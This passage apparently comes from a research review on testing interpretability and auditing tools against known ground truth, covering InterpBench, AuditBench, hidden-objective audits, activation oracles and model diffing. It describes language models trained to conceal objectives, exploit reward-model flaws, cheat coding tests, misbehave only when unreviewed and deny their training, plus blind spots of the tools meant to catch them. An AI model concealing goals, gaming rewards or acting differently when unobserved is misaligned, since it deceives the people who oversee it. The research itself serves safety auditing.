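- If they replace an assigned component's activation with the one it has for a different input, and make the matching change in the program, the transformer and the program still give the same output.
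- If they replace the activation of a component with no assigned step, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method used only the first two requirements, and components outside the intended circuit still affected the output of the networks it produced. Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement to prevent this. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until each one met the second and third requirements on every validation example. The weights of the finished networks were distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit-discovery method on InterpBench, ordinary and compiled networks, and the InterpBench results were closer to the ordinary results than the compiled results were.

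They then used the 16 networks to compare five discovery methods. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and measures the effect, beat three of the others. It was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates those effects from gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes). The ordinary version of edge attribution patching did poorly.

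ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher about 74 percent of the time. Earlier comparisons had not shown a significant difference between the two, but they covered few tasks and relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand.

However, the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to satisfy the requirements perfectly. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on an ordinary language model.

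### How far the answer key escapes behavior

The ground truth for a compiled network comes from the program it was compiled from, so it doesn't depend on behavioral evidence. InterpBench's ground truth partly does, because Gupta and colleagues had to show that training had produced the circuit they intended, and they did this by intervening on components and checking outputs. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to pass a similar test in one tiny network.

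The third training requirement rules out many of these alternatives, because a component probably contributes nothing to the computation if replacing its activation never changes the output. But the requirement does not determine what happens inside the assigned components, so the answer key is more reliable about which components matter than about what each one computes. Which components matter is also somewhat uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with realistic values, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely accurate, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A zero may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives.

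InterpBench avoids the circularity that affects tests on GPT-2 small. A discovery method may use the network's outputs in its search, but researchers then score the circuit it finds against the one the designer built into the network. A different circuit scores lower even if it reproduces the outputs perfectly, whereas a faithfulness test on GPT-2 small would give the same mistake a perfect score.

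The harder problem is extrapolating to language models, because each InterpBench network does a single task and a language model does many at once. Gupta and colleagues still defend the benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on a large language model. That claim is too strong, given what they found about gradients. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about compiled networks. They call success on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", and they allow that some methods might depend on features that only real models have. A tool could therefore fail on compiled networks and still work on real models.

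One response is to build better test networks with known mechanisms. If these were realistic enough, researchers could test a tool on them directly instead of arguing about each possible source of error in turn. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits, and specifying those circuits in finer detail than whole attention heads. Richer networks might also allow a fair test of sparse autoencoders, which Gupta and colleagues left out because their networks had too few features.

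Making a test network more realistic tends to make its mechanism less certain. Researchers who train a network in the ordinary way do not know which algorithm it has learned. If they force it to learn a particular one, the forcing may make it unlike ordinary networks. The compressed sorting program had the first problem, and the small gradients in InterpBench are probably an example of the second. More realistic testbeds may still be worth building, but researchers would have to keep checking both the supposed mechanism and the realism, rather than simply adopting whichever tool scored highest.

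Newer benchmarks also differ in whether they use only constructed networks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes ordinary pretrained models as well as synthetic ones. According to *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), both of the benchmark's scores for circuits measure faithfulness, so on pretrained models the test again depends on outputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses only constructed networks. It adds new ones to InterpBench to train a tool that locates circuits in networks it has not seen, and reserves 16 cases for testing. The labels for both training and testing come from the designers' circuits. But the paper states that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so nobody can yet run the same test on a deployed language model.

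None of these networks was built to hide anything, but a researcher could write one that does. A short program could compute the right answer to a question and then report a different one whenever a certain token appeared. The researcher could then test whether a tool recovers the unreported answer, using the code as ground truth. This would be a small version of the test missing from premise 4, for cases where behavior misleads. But it would be far from strategic deception, because the program would have no representation of a listener and no goal that the false answer served. A tool that passed would have shown it can find a value that a network computes but does not report.

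## Models trained to have a known hidden behavior

To test a tool on a full-sized language model, researchers usually give a model organism to auditors who do not know its implanted behavior and see whether the auditors can find it. Because the researchers chose the behavior, they can check the answer without judging whether a transcript looks deceptive.

### Two ways to implant a behavior

The more direct method is to train on examples. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used it for half of the 56 models in *AuditBench*. For each behavior, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude play an assistant with that behavior and collected 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would act normally on most requests, then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce the assistant's replies.

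They trained the other half on descriptions of the behaviors. For each behavior, they generated 40,000 documents reporting evaluations in which a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 had shown it. When they later told the trained model in a prompt that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described. Researchers use the same method, synthetic document fine-tuning, to implant false beliefs.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts confessed to what they had learned on about 9 percent of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51 percent. A model that was hiding something would confess less often, so they added a second round of training. They used a language model to extract confessions, rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. A stronger variant also used the original confessions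 as examples of what not to say, and reduced the confession rates to about 1 and 2 percent.

The record of this training can serve as an answer key. Researchers who trained a model to favor Russia's interests, for example, know that they did so even when its answers look balanced. If auditors never see the key, they cannot adjust a tool until it gives the expected result. If they then use the tool to find the behavior, their finding is not just a repetition of a label someone supplied.

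### The hidden-objective audit

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a motive into a model and four other teams tried to discover it. The motive concerned reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's replies during training by imitating human judgment. The researchers invented 52 flaws that a reward model might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

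The model also exploited the remaining five. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. This behavioral check is well chosen because a model that had only memorized 47 behaviors would have failed it. However, the documents might have taught the other five behaviors directly, as the AuditBench documents taught theirs. The researchers also tested flaws they introduced only at test time, which helps guard against this possibility. Finally, they trained the model never to reveal why it behaved as it did.

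The four auditing teams knew nothing about this training. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams could search a representative sample of the training data, and all three answered correctly. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

The teams chatted with the model and cataloged its oddities, and asked it to rate its own personality. They also wrote the first words of its reply for it, which sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and took one researcher 90 minutes. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then get the full list of flaws by reading those documents or by asking the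 model what it knew about reward models.

There were only four teams, so the fourth may have failed for reasons other than its lack of data. Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small subset that explains what is wrong with the model. The teams were also looking for the cause of behavior that any user could notice, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe.

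### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that starts each investigation afresh. They made 56 models by combining 14 behaviors with the two implanting methods and the two kinds of training against confession. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

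The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them described the implanted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The best result, 58.0 percent, came from a black-box tool, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. This tool gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant, and the continuation may include information that the model leaves out of its replies as an assistant. A helper model writes 20 or 100 such texts at a time. Two similar tools that also used a helper to write many prompts reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Without the helper, all three tools did about as well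 as chat alone.

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. They helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on transcripts. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did worse with an internal tool than without one, by an average of 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained models. This pattern may depend as much on the traces each kind of training leaves in a model as on the tools.

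These success rates are generous in some respects, because the agent needed only one correct guess out of ten and Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the same 56 models. Many of the behaviors were hidden only in the sense that the model would not admit to them. Chat alone was enough to identify a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. An internal tool can add little in such cases, so a low average gain does not show that the tool would be useless on a model that behaved perfectly in conversation.

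### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They told a language model what the implanted behavior was, showed it a tool's outputs, and asked whether each one revealed the behavior or would lead an investigator to it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent.

The agent never called the plain text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

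Other tools misled the agent. One steering vector was meant to make models more honest, but it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have. The agent spent its time investigating these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

The agent also missed the significance of good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on coding tests by writing code that stores the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. You can see how these relate to the cheating if you already know about it, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for stored answers. It also misread black-box evidence, mistaking another model's growing enthusiasm, which was described in summaries of its conversations, for sycophancy.

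A judge who knows the answer can recognize a clue much more easily than an investigator who has to think of the right hypothesis. A safety team studying a new model is in the investigator's position, so a tool's score from an informed judge will tend to overstate its practical value. However, a better investigator might get more from the same outputs, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that further work on the tools could probably improve the agent's results.

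In one of the successes, a model had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behavior in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with two black-box tools. In the autoencoder runs, the agent took the features as a hint, asked the model about AI policy, and confirmed the bias from its replies. If the replies had not shown the bias, the agent would have had only the hint.

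### Secret words and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared neither in the model's training data nor in the prompts they used to collect activations. They had trained the oracle only on the original model, which had no secret word. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal method.

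On models that follow a concealed instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. Counting a third test, in which the secret was the user's gender, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three. That method has the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is". Even a modest success rate at identifying a secret word is informative, because the oracle is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary word by luck and was never given the word as a label.

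Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's own activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained separate oracles on the activations of the original model and of the copies. The results below are for copies that gave hints freely and were trained only on the word game.

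| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | How often it named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" had become bad at reporting "leaf" in particular. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested this oracle on a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf". The oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle, but the oracle failed to turn it into an answer. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored the correct word.

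One possible explanation is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout this oracle's training, so the word never helped it distinguish between answers and it learned to ignore the word. The experiments used one base model and five words. The differences were smaller on copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, where all the oracles performed worse.

Bersia and Gaintseva found the blind spot only because they already knew the word. A developer who suspects that a new model has a hidden goal may have no earlier version known to be free of it. If the developer trains an oracle on the new model's activations, the goal could be present throughout the oracle's training, as "leaf" was. The oracle might then find every secret the developer implants as a test and still miss the hidden goal.

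### What the answer key records

The answer key records what researchers trained a model to do, but the model may have learned something else. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people and tested whether an oracle could recover facts such as a person's favorite food from the name alone. The oracle succeeded about 14 percent of the time on the open models. The models answered open-ended questions about these facts with over 80 percent accuracy, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. The key counts each fact as learned, but if the models learned only to complete a certain kind of sentence, the oracle may have had less to find than the key implies.

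A model can also learn things that the key leaves out. When Donnelly and colleagues questioned their model organism about its training, its written reasoning sometimes discussed concealing information from the user. They could not tell whether it had learned this from the documents or from the later adversarial training. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had before using it in AuditBench. An auditor who reports one of these faults has found a real problem, but the answer is scored as wrong under the key.

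As with implanted beliefs, researchers check that an implant worked by observing the model's behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behavior, and confirmed that the behavior appeared more often than in Llama before this training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 200 prompts and has a language model answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares 11 earlier projects and finds that all report how often their models show the intended behavior.

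If the behavior does not appear often enough, researchers usually leave the model out of the study. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They audited only the 163 models that gave the biased answer often when the patient's description was meant to trigger it and rarely otherwise. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, similarly selected seven AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its behavior.

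Excluding models that never show the trained behavior is sensible, since little can be learned from a tool's failure to find a behavior that isn't there. But it limits what the tests can show. Suppose a team trains 100 models to pursue a secret goal, and in 80 of them it sees the goal affect the model's behavior in at least some situations. Some of the other 20 may have learned nothing, while others may have learned the goal and also learned to hide it from everyone, including the team. The team cannot tell these apart, so it drops all 20. If an interpretability tool then finds the goal in 60 of the remaining 80, its sensitivity is 75 percent for goals that the trainers can bring out, but unknown for goals that they cannot. Running the tool on the 20 dropped models would not fill this gap, because nobody could tell whether a positive result was a discovery or a false alarm.

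The experiments with implanted behaviors show that a tool can sometimes recover a fact from a model when the tool has not been given the fact and the model will not state it. That goes well beyond matching labels on transcripts. The experiments do not show that the tool would find a goal that never appears in any test, because the method excludes such cases before the tool is applied.

Implanted behaviors may also be easier to remove than a goal that develops throughout training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that further training on harmless, unrelated data can erase most implanted behaviors. It also mentions a proposal to study censored models instead, because they withhold real knowledge that nobody had to implant.

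### Behavior that only the trainer can bring out

Trainers can still come closer to the difficult case by making a behavior depend on a condition that the auditor does not know. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that no one would review their replies, and five matching control models that always behaved well. One of the misbehaving models would stop warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. They tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal a hidden behavior, and the models that had one did so no more often than the controls. Most of these attempts pressed the model to explain or admit its habit. An auditor would have had a better chance of seeing the behavior with a prompt that said no one would review the reply.

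Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behavior, without the condition that triggers it, and allowed the training to change only 5 percent of the model's weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior took it up more strongly than its control. The method therefore revealed a difference in the models' weights without the trigger. This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody has tested tools where behavior misleads. However, the auditor still has to guess which behavior to train for, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

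Kane and colleagues also tested the method on behavior that nobody had implanted. Other researchers had run a large automated search for prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B misbehave. They found prompts on which it falsely claims to have run code, but none on which it lashes out at the user or recommends hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the weights they had made available for training, the model reached 64 percent of the score that training all of them produced for false claims about code, and zero percent for the other two behaviors. The agreement is encouraging, but because nobody had implanted these behaviors, the ground truth was again what the model had visibly done. Qwen could still have a tendency to lash out that neither the search nor the training elicited.

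## Whether tools detect the behavior or traces of its training

When a tool finds an implanted behavior, it may have detected the behavior itself or a side effect of the training that implanted it. Researchers usually create a model organism by briefly training a finished model on examples about one subject. A fault that develops in ordinary training does so while the model is learning from examples about many subjects. A tool that relies on traces of brief, narrow training could do well on model organisms and still miss the same behavior in a released model.

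### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong these traces can be. They used model diffing, which means comparing a trained model's internals with those of the model from which its training began. They ran both models on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the implanted behavior, and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage. At each position *j*, they averaged the difference between the two models over all the passages:

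*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ in the trained model − *h*ⱼ in the original model)

If the training had changed the model only where the behavior was relevant, these averages would have contained little information about it.

They used Patchscope to read the averages. It inserts an activation into a prompt that gets a language model to repeat tokens, and records which tokens the model predicts. They also used *δ* as a steering vector while the trained model answered everyday requests. One of their models had developed a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about coffee for cat lovers.

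The 33 model organisms came from seven language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six were trained to give harmful advice in a particular field, six were trained to hide a secret word, and the last was the model trained to like cats. At the most revealing of the five positions, 20 to 80 percent of the tokens that Patchscope ranked highest were related to the subject of the training.

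Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the trained model and the original. It identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the readings did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings identified the details less often, earning at least 4 points out of 5 on 30 percent of the organisms, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them. For a model with false beliefs about baking, an answer that mentioned only cake earned 2 points. The readings therefore revealed what the training documents were about much more reliably than what the model had learned from them.

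Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can predict the examples better by leaning toward cake all the time, including on text where this doesn't help. To test the idea, they removed the lean by replacing the part of the trained model's activation that lies along *δ*:

*h*_new = *P* *h*_original + (*I* − *P*) *h*_trained, where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ / ‖*δ*‖²

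Multiplying an activation by *P* keeps only the part along *δ*, and multiplying it by *I* − *P* keeps the rest. After the replacement, all three models predicted the training documents less accurately. The Qwen and Llama models also predicted ordinary web text more accurately, as expected if the lean came from overfitting. The web text result was unclear for the Gemma model, in which replacing almost any direction did some harm.

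They consider such organisms unrealistic because the traces are much stronger than those of ordinary training. In one experiment, they compared organisms with versions of the same models from before chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned in chat training, yet the agent identified the narrow training about as well as before. When they applied the same analysis to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of it. Success on these organisms therefore shows that a tool can detect a signal that broader training may not leave.

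Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the training as possible. In their experiments, one unrelated passage for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. Belief in the false facts also weakened in the Llama model, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. In those two models, the readings faded while much of the behavior remained, which suggests that the method was mainly detecting a trace of the training.

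### Same behavior, different training

A model organism may be easier to investigate simply because it shows its behavior often. Comparisons between training methods are hard to interpret unless researchers control for how often the behavior appears, and few earlier benchmarks did. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for it across 61 small models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

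Each model had one of three harmless behaviors: stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food whenever food came up, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods for each behavior. Six of them used transcripts, synthetic documents, or direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For the seventh, they took a version of OLMo from before its original DPO training and repeated that training with the behavior worked into less than 2.5 percent of the examples. They intended this integrated method to resemble the way a fault might enter a model during normal development.

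The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models with a given behavior showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. For the OLMo models, the rates were about 23 to 31 percent for cake, 9 to 15 percent for Italian food and 75 to 81 percent for submarines. On unrelated prompts, no model in the main comparison showed its behavior more than 1 percent of the time. The researchers also showed replies to unrelated prompts to a language model that had not been told the behavior, and it could seldom guess the behavior. They left out the submarine models trained on documents because the language model could sometimes guess the behavior from their replies.

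The table gives Szablewski and colleagues' logit-lens results for the other five OLMo models that bring up submarines. They applied the lens both to the difference between the trained and original models and to the trained model alone. Each reading is the average probability that the lens gives to tokens related to the behavior, taken from whichever of three layers has the highest average.

| Training method | Brings up submarines | Reading of the difference | Reading of the model alone |
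|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.081% |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.051% |
| Later DPO | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.054% |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.024% |
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.024% |

The five models bring up submarines at similar rates, but the reading of the difference ranges from 3.4 to 68.7 percent. The lens would seem excellent to someone who tested it only on the model trained on unmixed transcripts, and would seem to barely work to someone who tested it only on the integrated model. Because the rates are similar, most of this gap must come from how each model acquired the habit rather than from how strong the habit is.

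Activation oracles varied in a similar way. Szablewski and colleagues compared each model's activations on 20 unrelated prompts with those of the model its training started from, gave an oracle the differences, and asked it general questions about what they contained. A language model that had not been told the behavior then tried to name it from the oracle's answers. It succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent on the integrated ones. Part of this drop may come from the comparison itself, because an integrated model differs from its starting point by a whole stage of ordinary preference training as well as by the implanted behavior.

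That explanation does not apply to the 96 distilled copies. To make each copy, Szablewski and colleagues trained an ordinary model on answers from a teacher model that had the behavior, until the copy showed the behavior about as often. The teacher and the copy always had different base models, because a copy with the same base might absorb hidden traces of the teacher along with its behavior. Accuracy on copies of the trained models averaged 16.3 percent. The average was 28.9 percent when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7 percent for documents, and 5.6 percent for DPO. The 5.6 percent may be mostly noise, since the researchers estimated that chance matches could account for up to 6.4 percent at one of the two layers they read.

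Szablewski and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the examples researchers use to implant a behavior are stylistically odd, while a copy learns from a teacher's ordinary replies. If this is right, much of the oracles' success on the trained models was due to the style of the training data.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a large, reliable drop with much less unrelated data. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. First, Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so mixing could weaken the behavior as well as the trace, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behavior constant. Second, Minder and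 colleagues trained each model in this experiment on 40,000 documents, while Szablewski and colleagues used fewer than 1,500 examples for any of their document-trained models, so there may have been less overfitting for the unrelated data to prevent.

Models that learned about submarines from newly generated examples were also generally harder to read than models that learned from adapted existing ones. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods gave the most readable models. The order of the training examples made little difference in the cake models, the only ones on which Szablewski and colleagues checked it. They recommend treating each model organism as one sample of the many ways to implant the same behavior, and testing each tool on several organisms. Their models are small and the behaviors harmless, so it is unclear from this suite how large the effects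 would be in a large model with a dangerous behavior.

### Closeness to the original model

Wang, Bau and Wallace judge an organism by what the finished model is like, whatever method produced it. They argue that it can stand in for a deployed model only if it meets three criteria:

- It shows the behavior reliably when the trigger is present, and rarely otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's general abilities. They measure these with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and with a test of chat quality.
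- Its outputs and activations look natural. They check whether a language model can tell its written reasoning on math problems from the original model's, and whether Patchscope reveals the subject of its training.

An organism that meets the first criterion can do badly on the others. One of the OLMo cake models, trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated data, scored 3.85 for chat quality, compared with 5.34 for the original OLMo. The two cake models trained on documents kept nearly all their chat quality, but 22 to 25 percent of the tokens Patchscope gave for them were about baking, while almost none were for the other cake models.

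Their remedy is to blend the trained model's weights with the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q* *W*_trained

They tried this on Llama models with implanted clinical biases, including one that recommends aggressive treatment for young patients. As they lowered *q* from 1, the model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original's, and its written reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's. The bias was still at full strength at *q* = 0.8, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to meet the first criterion. A developer of test models can therefore undo much of the damage with little loss of the implanted bias, as long as *q* is not lowered too far.

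Wang, Bau and Wallace also prefer DPO to training on example answers, and advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model organism's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the organism had picked up the style of the added data. After one such mixture, models used bullet points in 11.1 percent of their reasoning, up from 1.5 percent. Minder and colleagues advise the opposite, but the clinical models' activations already had almost no readable trace for mixing to remove.

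They then reran two tools on 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues' suite to test whether the tools work better or worse on organisms that stay close to the original. When they applied the logit lens to the trained models alone, its success rose with MMLU score. The rank correlation was 0.76 for MMLU, 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this counterintuitive, since a more natural organism should be harder to audit.

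Training method accounts for most of the correlation between MMLU scores and logit-lens readings. The DPO models tended to be higher on both than models trained on transcripts or documents. The correlation therefore doesn't show that preserving a model's knowledge makes its behavior easier to read, because DPO might separately preserve knowledge and make behavior easier to read.

Another analysis by Wang, Bau and Wallace shows how easily such a correlation can mislead. It covers 80 models from a different suite, each trained to follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Investigators recovered the rule more accurately from models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true of an investigator that used no tool and saw only ten of the model's decisions. Its success could not have depended on the model's general knowledge. Some rules were easier to guess, and training a model to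 follow those rules also damaged it less. When Wang, Bau and Wallace adjusted for the difficulty of the rule, the correlation disappeared.

Retraining all 80 models with DPO gave a cleaner comparison because it left each rule unchanged. The logit lens tended to improve most on models whose general abilities recovered most. In one case, the correct decision depended heavily on whether the car was a BMW. On cars that the rule usually rejects, the brand appeared among the lens's top ten tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterward. An investigator with the earlier readings usually found a rule based on price alone, but with the later ones it usually found that brand mattered too. This is better evidence that damage to a model can make the logit lens less useful. Most of the other tools showed no such pattern.

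### How far the two results conflict

Szablewski and colleagues found that realistic training often makes a behavior harder to read, while Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the logit lens works better on models closer to the original. The two papers define realism differently, but this explains little of the disagreement, because the integrated OLMo models are the most realistic by training method and also scored at least as well as the original on MMLU (38.9 to 42.8 percent, compared with 38.6 percent).

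The choice of tool explains much more. The correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens applied to the model alone. The correlation was only 0.16 for the lens applied to the difference between models, and slightly negative for activation oracles. None of these other correlations was statistically significant, but with only 19 models, the uncertainty is large. For oracles applied to differences, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.54 to 0.42, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

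The submarine models show that both findings can be true of the same models. Of the five, the integrated model had the highest MMLU score and the strongest reading when the lens was applied to the model alone, but the weakest reading of the difference. The model trained on unmixed transcripts had by far the strongest reading of the difference and one of the two weakest when read alone.

The readings of models alone are also very low. Even the integrated submarine model's reading was below 0.1%. It came from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that no reading of a model alone rose above their noise floor. They estimated that floor by scoring models for behaviors the models did not have. The tokens Wang, Bau and Wallace list for the submarine model include "ships" and "Mines", but also "rail" and "defenders". The original OLMo might give such tokens a similar probability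 on the same text. If so, the correlation of 0.76 may show only that models close to the original give similar readings to it. Scoring the original in the same way would test this.

The clinical models do not settle the question, because the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Among models biased by patients' race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (rank correlation 0.49). Among models biased by gender, it revealed less of the bias in those with better chat quality (−0.40).

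The two results conflict much less than they appear to. There is fairly strong evidence that tools which compare two models work best when narrow training has left a conspicuous trace, and much worse when the model learned the behavior from another model's replies or as a small part of ordinary training. There is only weak evidence that realistic model organisms are easier to interpret without comparing two models, except perhaps where the alternative is a badly damaged model.

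### Whether success on implants carries over

A tool should at least detect implanted behaviors regardless of how researchers implanted them before it is used to support claims about unplanned ones. Activation oracles did not meet this requirement in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. If a tool were equally accurate after narrow training, after integrated training and on distilled copies, developers would have some reason to expect similar accuracy on unplanned behaviors, but only a modest one, because someone would still have chosen every behavior in the test. Szablewski and colleagues also expect behaviors that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, and their integrated method changes only one late stage.

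Researchers could test directly whether a tool needs the trace. Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from a trained model's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. Researchers could repeat this and check whether the model still states the false facts and whether other tools can still detect them. If the model lost the trace but kept the behavior, a tool that still worked would probably be detecting something the behavior depends on.

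Unplanned faults would provide much stronger evidence. A developer could run its tools on each new model before release and record every warning. Over the following months, users and outside researchers would discover faults that the release tests had missed. The developer could count how many of these faults its tools had flagged, and how many other warnings investigators had looked into without finding anything. This would give an estimate of how often internal tools catch what behavioral tests miss. The record would have to exist before anyone discovered the fault, so that nobody could read the fault into it with hindsight. The count would still omit faults that nobody discovered.

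None of the three suites contains such a case. Wang, Bau and Wallace's clinical biases imitate faults that a medical model might absorb, but they were still implanted. Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, and their method found little or nothing. Broad training may leave no strong bias on unrelated text, or it may leave traces that this method cannot detect.

Kane and colleagues came closer when their method detected Qwen's unplanned habit of falsely claiming to have run code, but this was a single fault that other researchers had already found by prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues may have more cases in their records, if they counted any reports of Llama's own faults as wrong. Someone could check those reports to see how often internal tools led an auditor to a real, unplanned fault, and compare that with the tools' success on the implanted behaviors.

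## Tests that do not use behavioral labels

When researchers implant a behavior in a model, they know what a tool should find. A developer auditing a new model doesn't, and would benefit from a way to check tools without first establishing how the model behaves. Researchers have tested whether a tool's description of an activation contains enough information to reconstruct that activation, whether editing the description changes the model as expected, whether different tools agree, and whether an explanation is good enough to prove something about the model. None of these tests needs a label such as "deceptive", but most still use the model's outputs at some step.

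### From an activation to words and back

In May 2026 Anthropic released the natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe activations by trying to rebuild them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a text and record its activation *h* at one layer and one token.
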